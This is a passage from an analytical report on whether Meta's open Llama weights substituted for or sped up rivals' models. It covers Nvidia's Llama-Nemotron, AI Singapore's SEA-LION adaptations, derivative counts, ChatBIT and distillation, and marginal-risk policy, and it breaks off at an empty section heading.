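Armed forces rarely publish what it takes to replace one base model with another, but two civilian developers, Nvidia and AI Singapore, have published much more. Nvidia rebuilt several Llama models to run faster on its chips while also pretraining its own models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Llama to Southeast Asian languages and later did the same with models from Google, Alibaba and Nvidia.

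### Cutting 405 billion parameters to 253 billion

*Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy et al., 2025) describes three reasoning models that Nvidia made from Llama 3.1 and 3.3. The largest, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, started as the conversation-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B. At two bytes per weight, that model takes up 810 gigabytes of memory, but a standard server with eight H100s has only 640. Nvidia wanted a model that would fit on one such server and answer faster.

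Nvidia began with Puzzle, its method for finding a more efficient design for a trained model. Each Llama layer has an attention step and a feed-forward block, and Nvidia built a library of replacements for these parts. Some dropped attention altogether, and others had a narrower feed-forward block, from 87 percent of the original width down to 10 percent. Nvidia trained each replacement separately to give the same output as the original part for the same input.

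Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so even ten options per layer would allow 10¹²⁶ different models, far too many to build and test. Puzzle scores each option by itself instead. If q(i, b) is the quality of option b in layer i, an optimisation program looks for the choices that make

q(1, b₁) + q(2, b₂) + … + q(126, b₁₂₆)

as large as possible while the time and memory they need stay within set limits. The sum is an approximation, because replacements that work well separately may work badly together.

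Removing attention steps left several feed-forward blocks in a row. Normally the second block, F₂, has to wait for the first, F₁, because it works on the first one's result:

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

If the first block, F₁, changes its input x only slightly, the second block, F₂, gives nearly the same output for x as for x + F₁(x). Nvidia could then give both blocks the same input and merge them into one wider block, which a set of chips can compute in parallel. The finished model had 253 billion parameters and produced answers 1.71 times as fast as Meta's model.

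The rebuilt model needed more training to recover what it had lost. Nvidia distilled the original Llama into it on 65 billion tokens, then continued pretraining on another 88 billion from a dataset assembled for its own Nemotron-H model family. The smaller model then scored 88.1 percent on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 88.6 for Llama 3.1 405B. On RULER, which tests how well a model handles long texts, it scored 83.2, compared with 73.7 for Llama.

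This recovery training took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations by the compute rule, including those used to run the original Llama as the teacher. That is less than 1 percent of the operations in Meta's pretraining run. The estimate leaves out the training of the replacement parts.

### Reasoning training

Nvidia next fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, many of them from DeepSeek-R1. The full set had 33 million examples, about 4 million of which included written-out reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models helped to prepare the set, including one that extracted mathematics problems from forum posts and checked whether the solutions reached the right answer. The training became unstable after one pass through the data, and Nvidia had to restart it with some settings reset.

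Fine-tuning brought the model close to R1, its teacher, on several tests. To surpass R1, Nvidia used reinforcement learning with the same group-based method that DeepSeek had used to train it. Nvidia first removed questions that its mid-sized Llama-Nemotron answered correctly at least three quarters of the time, since easy questions teach a strong model little. The model then wrote 16 answers to each remaining question, and Llama 3.3 70B judged whether they agreed with the known answer. This stage took about 140,000 H100-hours, or ten days on 576 chips, compared with the roughly 31 million H100-hours Meta reported for pretraining Llama 3.1 405B.

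The scores are percentages:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 20.0 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 |

Nvidia's model leads R1 by less than one problem out of 30 on each of the two mathematics tests, and by about nine questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. Its gains over the original Llama are far too large to be chance. Nvidia achieved them using a base model from Meta and a teacher model from DeepSeek, both given away, but also through work that few other developers could have afforded or organised.

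Comparing the smallest Llama-Nemotron with a DeepSeek model gives a rough test of how much that work mattered. Both companies made reasoning models by training Llama 3.1 8B on R1's solutions. Nvidia's scored 61.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 54.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek's scored 50.4 and 49.0. Nvidia used more data and several more stages of training, which seems to have produced a better model from the same weights. Nvidia's mid-sized model did slightly better than DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama on GPQA Diamond, but slightly worse on AIME 2024 and 12 points worse on a programming test. Bercovich and colleagues attribute the programming result to an early version of their training data.

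### Nvidia's own base models

Nvidia could already pretrain large models when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. A month earlier, in June 2024, it had published a report on Nemotron-4 340B, which it had pretrained itself. It used that model to help write science questions for Llama-Nemotron. The recovery data came from Nemotron-H, which was also Nvidia's own model. The company was therefore building models on Llama and on its own bases at the same time, and the two lines shared data and tools.

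Nvidia uses the name Nemotron for both its Llama-based models and models it pretrained itself. The Llama-based models have "Llama" at the start of their full names, as Meta's licence requires. The Nemotron 3 models, announced in December 2025, are a separate family that Nvidia pretrained. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), they use a small part of their weights for each token and combine attention with Mamba layers. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas attention keeps keys and values for every earlier token. Meta's weight tables do not fit this design. The models come in sizes of 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters.

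Nvidia applied at least one method it had demonstrated on Llama to its own models. Puzzle's first published results were on Llama 3.1 70B. Nvidia's 2025 report on Nemotron-H credits Puzzle as one of two sources for MiniPuzzle, which Nvidia used to cut its 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion. This supports part of the foundation claim, because Nvidia improved the technique on Meta's weights before applying it to its own. Nvidia would probably have developed something similar anyway, since it had large models of its own to practise on and, as a chip seller, good reason to make models run well on its chips.

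Nvidia could reuse only some of its Llama work with a new base model. The library of replacement parts was useless for any other model because each part imitated a specific part of Llama. Nvidia could still use the search program, the training software and the 33 million examples, which are ordinary text. But Llama 3.3 70B had written some of the answers in those examples, so under Meta's naming rule a developer would have to replace those answers before training a model whose name didn't start with "Llama".

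### SEA-LION's bases

AI Singapore calls its models SEA-LION, for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. According to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, SEA-LION began in 2023 and is one of two language models in a S$70 million government programme. AI Singapore pretrained the first, fairly small SEA-LION models itself and later adapted other developers' models.

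*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced versions built on Llama and on Google's Gemma. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a competing model, gives the base of a Llama version as "Llama 2 8B", but Meta never released Llama 2 in that size, so an 8-billion-parameter base must come from Llama 3 or one of its successors.

| SEA-LION version | Base | Continued pretraining, in billions of tokens |
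|---|---|---|
| v3 | Llama 8B, Gemma 2 9B | not compared here |
| v4 | Gemma 3 | about 500 |
| v4 | Qwen3-32B | about 100 |
| v4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B | none listed, post-training only |
| v4.8 | Nemotron 3, 30B and 120B | 150 and 33.5 |

AI Singapore was already using Google's models alongside Meta's before the Qwen version, which news coverage in November 2025 described as a switch from Meta to Alibaba. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists variants on four bases, still including Llama. Trying several bases is a sensible precaution, since the programme doesn't control any of them.

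The most widely repeated reason for choosing Qwen was that Llama was poor at the region's languages. Global Times' *China launches AI ETFs as Singapore drops Meta model for Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) took this explanation from a statement by Alibaba, which had an obvious interest in it. AI Singapore's own description of the model, which FriendliAI's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT (Instruct model)* (2025) reproduces, praises Qwen3's reasoning and its support for more than 100 languages but doesn't criticise Llama. Size may also have mattered, because neither Llama 3 nor Llama 4 included a model near 32 billion parameters.

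Alibaba also gave technical support for the training, according to TechNode (2025), while AI Singapore contributed regional data and did the evaluation. The 100 billion additional tokens were a small fraction of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B, so AI Singapore was relying on Alibaba about as heavily as it had relied on Meta.

According to Computer Weekly, AI Singapore said its Qwen-based model ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, its own set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. The ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement came from replacing Llama, because the Qwen model had four times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and AI Singapore had also changed the training data. A fair comparison would require training Llama and Qwen models of similar size on the same regional text.

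### What AI Singapore had to redo in 2026

AI Singapore published a much fuller account in September 2026, when it adapted two Nemotron 3 models. In *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), it reports that it continued pretraining the 30-billion-parameter model for 114 hours and the 120-billion-parameter model for 187 hours, each on 32 Nvidia H200 chips. The training text covered regional languages, reasoning and code, and included passages paired with their English translations.

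It then trained both models to answer questions, partly on a stock of regional examples and partly by distillation from the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores the possible tokens at each position. With p(x) for the teacher's probability and q(x) for the student's, training reduces

the sum over all tokens of q(x) × log(q(x)/p(x))

This formula swaps the roles of teacher and student in ordinary distillation. It penalises the student most for giving a high probability to tokens that the teacher gives a low one, and it applies this penalty to the sort of text the student generates. The method is simplest when both models share a vocabulary, so a developer who changes the base model will usually want to change the teacher too.

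Post-training took 12 hours for the smaller model and 24 for the larger, initially on 72 and 112 chips respectively. Including continued pretraining, the total was about 13,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the final runs cost around $53,000, roughly a thousandth of the S$70 million programme. Failed runs, salaries and data preparation would add substantially to that, but computing costs alone would be unlikely to stop an organisation of this kind from switching to a newer base model.

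These are the SEA-HELM scores before and after, out of 100:

| | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | SEA-LION v4.8 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven languages | 46.89 | 51.57 | 49.30 | 63.44 |
| Burmese | 3.23 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Tamil | 22.50 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Thai | 62.90 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |

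AI Singapore's own scores show the smaller model doing slightly worse in Thai than Nemotron 3 Nano, whose base model it started from, although AI Singapore writes that it improved in all seven languages. The larger model improved in every language. AI Singapore built both the test and the models, and it may have chosen training examples that resemble the test, but it ran every model eight times on each question to average out chance differences.

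The scores before adaptation also show that a developer doesn't always pick the base that is strongest in its languages. Nemotron 3 Super could do almost nothing in Burmese. AI Singapore lists Nvidia as a joint developer in its results, so it may have valued Nvidia's help more than the base's initial language ability.

After the move, AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca team had extended Llama's vocabulary to solve a similar problem. AI Singapore postponed such a change and acknowledged that more training text could not fully make up for the inefficient tokenizer.

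AI Singapore could reuse most of the rest when it moved to Qwen. It already had more than a trillion tokens of regional text, from which it sampled the 100 billion. It also had SEA-HELM, whose questions native speakers had helped to write, and staff who knew how to adapt a model. These had taken years to build, and they work with any base model. The staff gained some of their experience from the Llama versions and some from the Gemma versions, but nothing AI Singapore has published separates what they learned from each.

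AI Singapore could skip a training stage when the base model was strong enough. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists only post-training for the version based on Qwen3.6-27B, and that version keeps Qwen's standard tokenizer.

### Counting derivatives

Many other developers now start from Qwen. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen on its site. According to Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research, that was 4.7 times the number derived from Llama, which puts the Llama count at about 32,000.

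The total depends heavily on what counts as a derivative. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 at about the same time. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that in mid-2025 over 113,000 models on the site used Qwen as a base, but over 200,000 carried a Qwen tag.

Lambert and Brand (2026) used a stricter method in *The ATOM Report*. They counted only models that had more than five downloads and whose uploaders had named a parent from a list of about 1,500 prominent models. They excluded copies that had only been repackaged to run on personal computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. These are shares of new uploads, so they mix developers who left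 Llama with newcomers who never used it. Meta still kept about a tenth of new derivatives during a year when it released few models, so some developers evidently saw no need to move.

All such counts depend on what uploaders choose to disclose. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face and found that about 60 percent had no description or one that didn't usefully identify the original model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found descriptions for only 67 percent of models, which may be an improvement, but a description need not name the parent. Merging the weights of several models also makes their ancestry harder to reconstruct, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026).

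A label that names only the immediate parent can also hide an older one. Somebody who fine-tunes DeepSeek's distilled Llama 3.3 70B may correctly name DeepSeek's model as the parent, and the new model then counts toward DeepSeek in a tally by parent company. Models that nobody uploads, such as Defense Llama and ChatBIT, don't appear in such a tally. Yi-34B wouldn't count either, since 01.AI used Llama's design but apparently not its weights.

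The counts also weight every upload equally, so a LoRA file that a student trained in an afternoon adds as much to the total as Llama-Nemotron Ultra. The counts are reasonable evidence of which models developers find convenient, but poor evidence of how much capability anybody gained.

### Meta's reported use of Qwen

By late 2025, Meta itself was reportedly using Alibaba's Qwen to help train a new model. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, described a model codenamed Avocado that Meta might keep closed and sell access to. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Meta's team was training Avocado with the help of several outside models, including Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Decoder contrasted the use of Qwen with Zuckerberg's earlier warnings about Chinese censorship.

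The DIGITIMES article *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development* adds that it was unclear which Qwen model Meta had used. It also refers to OpenAI's "proprietary systems", which is probably a mistake, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model and Chow and Jiang's *AI race* also describes the outside models as open.

The report doesn't establish that Meta started from Qwen's weights, and Meta had little need to, given its data centres. Meta could have used Qwen to write training examples or grade answers, much as Nvidia did for Llama-Nemotron. That would have saved some work without making Meta dependent on Alibaba, since other models can do the same jobs.

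Avocado's planned spring 2026 release and closed design fit Muse Spark, which Meta released that April. If they are the same model, Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark, may also have learned something from Qwen indirectly, though a count of Qwen's derivatives would not include it.

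## Did the releases replace rivals' work or speed it up?

By late 2025 most developers who wanted to leave Llama could switch to another model, and Meta itself was reportedly using other companies' open models. That fits the substitution claim, but it describes only the end of the period. People disagree mainly about 2023 and 2024, when there were fewer models to choose from and the developers of some later alternatives had access to Llama's papers and code.

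### The case for substitution

The argument that Llama only substituted for other models depends on three premises: other developers had released comparable weights or soon would, users could easily switch to those weights, and the other developers would have released them at about the same time even if Meta had withheld Llama. If all three are true, withholding Llama would have changed little. People who make the argument usually defend the first two premises and assume the third.

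Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that AI development was so competitive that releasing any one model didn't give away a massive advantage over the next best. He also argued that closing models wouldn't keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage and a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal. He thought closing models would likely leave a few large companies and those adversaries with the best ones, while start-ups and universities went without.

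Stealing a closed model could replace an open release only for some users. A spy agency that stole one would have good reason to hide it, and would be unlikely to share it with a police college in Zhejiang or let a professor name it in a journal. Theft is therefore a more plausible substitute for a state's most important projects than for the ordinary research that makes up most of the public record on Llama in China.

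Hannas, the Georgetown analyst, was talking about people and ideas when he told Reuters that he didn't see how the United States could keep China out of the "cookie jar". Pomfret and Pang quoted him alongside a 2023 count by his centre, which found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general artificial intelligence. With that many institutions at work, somebody in China was going to train good language models, but the count doesn't show when. Without that date, it can't be used to work out how much time the Llama releases saved.

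*China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), a think-tank commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation that was critical of Meta's plans, appeared four days after the ChatBIT news. It called Llama 13B "not particularly powerful", pointed out that DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivalled Llama 3 70B on most benchmarks, and concluded that the PLA's use of Llama was no great worry. But it opposed open release of much stronger models, because a model well ahead of China's own would let China catch up overnight. It also expected American export controls on chips to widen the gap between the two countries. DeepSeek's release of R1 eleven weeks later was early evidence against that forecast, but the argument against releasing much stronger models doesn't depend on it.

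Chinese open-weight models of similar strength followed Meta's releases within months. Yi-34B came out in early November 2023, three and a half months after Llama 2 70B. Alibaba released Qwen2-72B in June 2024, seven weeks after Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek released V3 that December, five months after Llama 3.1 405B. In each case the Chinese developer reported scores that matched or beat Meta's model on most of the tests it published. Developers choose which tests to publish, so the true gaps may have been longer. Still, a Chinese user who couldn't download Llama would typically have waited months rather than years for a comparable model.

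Switching to another base model was cheap too. AI Singapore's final training runs for two models on a new base cost roughly $53,000 in computing, and ChatBIT's training probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The ChatBIT team could have reused all 100,000 of its records to fine-tune another model, though it would have had to repeat its tests. Easy switching supports the substitution claim less than it seems to, because a user who can move its data, software and experience to a new base can also take whatever it learned from Llama.

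Zuckerberg has since become more cautious. In July 2025 he wrote that the risks of superintelligence might require Meta to be more selective about what it open-sources (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Withholding a model would achieve little if others were about to release a similar one, so he presumably thinks a release can matter if the model is far enough ahead.

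### The case for a foundation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out much of the opposing argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), six years before the first LLaMA. Because software and knowledge of algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, publishing them spreads the current state of the art faster. Bostrom expected this effect to be small, since so much was already public. He was more concerned about the longer term. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. In a close race, the leader can't pause to work on safety, or accept a safety measure that slows its system, without losing its lead.

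Bostrom was writing mainly about source code and scientific ideas. Released weights also include the results of the developer's computing and data. Anyone who downloaded Llama 3.1 405B got the result of about 31 million H100-hours of pretraining by Meta, on chips that a Chinese company could not legally buy. But the download only brings a rival up to the level of the released model. To surpass that model, the rival needs its own chips and data, and the two competing claims differ on what happens then.

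Let R(t) be the best model that a rival could make for itself at time t, and L the level of the model that Meta released. After the release, the rival can use whichever is better:

max(R(t), L)

If the release doesn't affect R, the level of the rival's own models, it stops mattering once R(t) reaches L, the level of Llama. The rival gains a few months and afterwards is where it would have been anyway. The stronger form of the foundation claim is that the release also raises R, because the rival's own later models come sooner or turn out better. The benefit could then continue long after everyone had stopped using Llama.

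Weights mostly produce a temporary gain, so a lasting one has to come from published methods, shared tools or people. Meta's papers narrowed the choices a new developer had to test, although most of the components they described were older. Shared tools are a clearer example of a lasting gain. EleutherAI says Meta benefits from Llama being the standard for open-weight software, but rivals such as 01.AI also benefited because their models could run on software written for Llama.

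The least visible way the releases can speed up rivals' work is by building their engineers' skills. Bostrom mentions staff moving between companies as an important way for ideas to spread. He also cites an older finding from economics that firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill they need to understand and use other people's results. A laboratory can build some of that skill cheaply by practising on a downloaded model, learning which data help, how to test the results and how to fit the model onto its hardware. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca team did all of this in its spare time.

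Such practice covers only part of what a developer needs for pretraining. Fine-tuning a model with LoRA on eight chips doesn't teach engineers how to filter three trillion tokens of text or keep a thousand chips working together for weeks. Showing that engineers carried know-how from Llama to China's leading models would require tracing people from one project to the other, and there seems to be no such study.

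In a 2024 article, Cheung made the best-known case that Llama was a foundation for the Chinese military. He calls it "a preferred model" for military and security applications and writes that open models can accelerate innovation. He also reports that Chinese researchers complained that its training data was too general and included too little Chinese. His examples show that these researchers chose Llama, but he doesn't count how many comparable projects chose another model. Patent applications from the same year name Llama alongside ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan, so it may have been a preferred model, but calling it the preferred one would be an overstatement. More importantly, he never compares any project with what its team could have done with another base model.

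### How many months ChatBIT gained

ChatBIT is a convenient case for such a comparison, because its base model is known and the dates of the alternatives are public. Suppose the team had everything else ready, including the records, the chips and the staff, on date S. Let A be the date on which LLaMA-13B became available and B the date on which a good enough substitute did. Then

time saved = max(S, B) − max(S, A)

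Copies of LLaMA-13B were circulating from 3 March 2023. The most similar Chinese model was Baichuan-13B, which had the same number of parameters. TechNode's *Sogou founder’s AI startup launches second LLM one month after first* (2023) reported its release on 11 July. If the team was ready by 3 March, LLaMA saved it 130 days. If it was ready on 1 May, the saving was 71 days, and if it was ready on or after 11 July, there was none.

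The team hasn't said when it was ready. It probably chose its base before 18 July 2023, since Llama 2 13B would have been the obvious choice after that. If the team was equally likely to be ready on any day between 3 March and 11 July, it saved about two months on average. That assumption is a guess, but the maximum saving of four months doesn't depend on it. By the time the paper came out in June 2024 (or March, according to Cheung's notes), Baichuan-13B had been available for at least eight months, so the team could have used it and still published on the same day.

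Nor would waiting have left the team with a worse model. Baichuan trained its 13-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens of Chinese and English, 40 percent more than Meta had used for LLaMA-13B, and released a version tuned for conversation at the same time. These are the scores that the company published for its own models and others, in percent, on the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval and the English ones of MMLU:

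| Model | Available from | C-Eval (Chinese) | MMLU (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-7B | November 2022 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | March 2023 | 28.5 | 46.3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | March 2023 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Baichuan-7B | June 2023 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| Baichuan-13B | July 2023 | 52.4 | 51.6 |

Baichuan had an interest in these results, and it appears to have made at least one copying error. On two further sets of exam questions, it gives ChatGLM-6B the same scores, to two decimal places, as an unrelated model. However, its score for LLaMA-13B agrees with the Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca team's measurement.

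The table also shows that the answer depends on what the user wanted. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), the largest version of BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, came out on 12 July 2022, more than seven months before LLaMA. BLOOM's developers also fine-tuned a version called BLOOMZ to follow instructions in many languages. The 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ did better in Chinese than LLaMA-13B, although its training on task prompts probably helped it with the exam format. A team that cared only about Chinese exam questions therefore gained no time from LLaMA.

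Another early option was ChatGLM-6B. According to its notes, it was trained on about a trillion tokens of Chinese and English, then tuned for conversation, and could run on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Dong (2023), a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the model family, dates ChatGLM to 14 March 2023, eleven days after the LLaMA leak. If ChatGLM-6B would have been good enough for ChatBIT, LLaMA saved the team eleven days at most.

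LLaMA-13B had a clear lead over both in English, however, and open-source intelligence on foreign armed forces involves a lot of English text. Without it, a team that needed a model to read English this well on modest hardware would have had to wait longer, though a team with better hardware might not have had to wait at all. Tsinghua University's *GLM-130B* describes a Chinese and English model from 2022 that did slightly better than GPT-3 on MMLU and ran on one server with eight A100 chips. LLaMA-13B also did about as well as GPT-3, with a tenth of GLM-130B's parameters. Fine-tuning GLM-130B in the ordinary way would have taken about two terabytes of memory, compared with 200 gigabytes for LLaMA-13B. Meta's release therefore let this kind of user work with an existing level of ability using about a tenth of the memory.

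### Whether Llama brought its own substitutes sooner

The weakest part of the four-month maximum is its assumption that Baichuan-13B would have come out in July 2023 whatever Meta did. Baichuan's 7-billion-parameter model had LLaMA's design, and the company based Baichuan-13B on that model. If Llama's release made Baichuan faster, Baichuan-13B isn't an independent substitute, and comparing the two dates understates what Llama contributed. Without Llama, B in the formula would be later, and the time saved would grow by the same amount.

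Baichuan's speed strengthens the objection. Wang Xiaochuan, who had earlier founded the search company Sogou, set up Baichuan in April 2023 and released its first model two months later. By the compute rule, training the model took 5 × 10²² operations, which at Meta's efficiency is about 87,000 A100-hours, or four days on a thousand chips. On that schedule the company had little time to invent and compare designs, so adopting one that Meta had already tested at several sizes must have been attractive.

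EleutherAI replied, in the case of Yi-34B, that the components were already public and that Meta had withheld what is harder to replace. Baichuan had to collect its own bilingual text and build its own training system. It also quickly changed parts of the design. Baichuan-13B marks each token's position with a different method, and the company measured it generating text about 31 percent faster than LLaMA-13B.

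This reply limits the size of the effect but doesn't remove it. If Baichuan had needed six weeks to assemble and test a similar design from the older papers, its 13-billion-parameter model would have come out in late August, and the most time ChatBIT could have saved would rise from 130 days to 172. Only a much longer delay would bring the saving to years. That could have happened if, without Llama, Chinese companies had kept their weights private. TechNode reported that Baichuan stressed that China urgently needed its own open-source ecosystem for large models, and Llama's success may well have contributed to that view. But Tsinghua had released GLM-130B the summer before, so Chinese developers didn't need Meta's example to think of publishing weights.

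ChatGLM-6B is the best evidence against a strong version of the objection. Its design came from the same group's earlier work, and it appeared about two weeks after Meta's paper, too soon for the group to have chosen a design and trained a model on a trillion tokens in response. The group could also handle large training runs. Training its GLM-130B on 400 billion tokens took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, four times as many as training LLaMA-13B. China therefore had at least one independent line of open-weight models before Llama. Meta may have influenced this line later. ChatGLM2-6B, from June 2023, adopted several components that Llama uses, although the group could have taken them from the older papers that Llama drew on.

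### Whether free weights discouraged pretraining

An open release could also slow a rival down. A laboratory that can download a good model has less reason to pay to train one, and may never learn how. Bostrom cites an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, giving innovations away reduces growth because companies then invest less in their own. If Meta's releases had this effect in China, they would have kept Chinese developers dependent on an American base and a generation behind it.

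There is little sign that the releases replaced work at the companies that mattered most. Baichuan, Alibaba, 01.AI and DeepSeek all had access to Llama's weights in 2023 and pretrained their own models anyway. They had commercial reasons to do so, since Llama was weak in Chinese and the first version's licence ruled out commercial use. Baichuan mentioned this restriction when advertising its own more permissive terms. The companies' models also turned out to be much better in Chinese than those adapted from Llama.

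OpenAI's closed products seem to have motivated Chinese developers more than anything Meta released. Dong said in 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown a generational gap between OpenAI and Chinese research on large models. A company that wants to close that gap has to learn pretraining, even if it can download Llama.

Few of the smaller users had a pretraining programme to give up. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca team couldn't have paid for one, and the ChatBIT researchers wanted a tool for a paper. Free weights may have kept some middle-sized laboratories from pretraining their own models, but laboratories rarely announce the projects they decided against, so this effect would be hard to see even if it were large.

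### Learning from closed models

A company that keeps its weights secret still has to show customers its model's answers, and rivals can train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation. In 2026 distillation replaced Llama as the main American complaint about Chinese AI. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of it in February, and in April the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" against leading American models. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and claimed it matched the best Western models, critics immediately attributed its performance to distillation.

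*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a 2026 article by Cheung, reviews dozens of Chinese papers, several of which have military connections. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counter-terrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, used answers from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to improve another model's reasoning. Members of a PLA unit trained small models on GPT-3.5's outputs to summarize computer code, and reported no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision. Cheung expects the papers to understate what Chinese laboratories can do now, because military and academic journals publish work one to two years after it is done.

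The published military studies deal with narrow tasks and with models from 2022 to 2024. Like the Llama papers, they show interest and some competence, but most of the applications are proposals. Cheung's evidence about the big commercial models is also indirect. In a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. Distillation would explain this, but so would training on ordinary web pages, which since 2022 have contained huge numbers of copied conversations with American chatbots.

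Three of the article's references also don't match the claims they're cited for. For example, a claim about training a classifier on Claude's outputs cites a paper on attacks against military command systems. The titles suggest that the three notes got mixed up, so the papers may well support what Cheung reports. He concludes that distillation plays an important but "not decisive" role in China's AI industry.

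Distillation supports the substitution claim in one respect, because rivals could still have learned something from Llama's answers if Meta had kept the model closed but sold access to it. However, a company can block accounts, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Distillation also needs a student model that is already fairly capable. Stanford made Alpaca by training Meta's weights on OpenAI's answers, and DeepSeek trained Llama and Qwen models on R1's solutions. Open weights therefore make it easier for a developer without a base model to copy other companies' closed models. By 2026 the leading Chinese companies had their own base models and no longer needed Meta's for this purpose.

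### Marginal risk

The substitution claim requires a comparison that policy researchers call marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes judging open models by the risk they add to what closed models and older technology such as search engines already make possible. An analyst first identifies a specific threat, then estimates how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse, including work on phishing and biological weapons, and found that most had skipped some of these steps.

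The threat from ChatBIT is that PLA analysts get a better tool for reading public sources. Without Llama, its developers would have had BLOOMZ, ChatGLM-6B and, from July 2023, Baichuan-13B. The evidence of added risk is that Llama may have saved them at most about six months, on a system that nobody has shown to be in service. The United States can't do much to defend against analysts who read its websites faster, but the risk Llama added is small. The largest uncertainty is whether practice on Llama helped the same people do better work later.

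In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used this kind of reasoning in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had requested in an executive order the previous October. The NTIA weighed the marginal risks and benefits of open weights, including for competition with China. It warned that rival states could use American models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, and that open weights could undercut controls on chip exports. It also said that American influence could benefit if other countries built on American models. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the technology and be ready to act.

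That was a reasonable position for models of the time, but measuring each release against whatever is already available can miss the combined effect of many releases. Suppose Meta releases a model slightly better than Alibaba's best, reasoning that it adds little, and Alibaba then does the same. After ten rounds, everyone can download a far more capable model, although no single release added much. The test works for one developer's decision when the others would go ahead regardless, but less well when each is responding to the rest.

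In January 2025 the Commerce Department wrote a similar comparison into an export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less capable than the best open one, since restricting their weights would be pointless if anyone could download something better. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, was below the threshold anyway. The Trump administration announced in May that it was dropping the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

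In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which said that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had geostrategic value. The plan left the decision to release a model to its developer. The same month, Acen argued from the ChatBIT case that open-source AI had outpaced regulatory oversight and that international bodies were neglecting its military use. Neither document estimates how much sooner anyone reached a capability because of an open release.

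### Evidence that would separate the two claims

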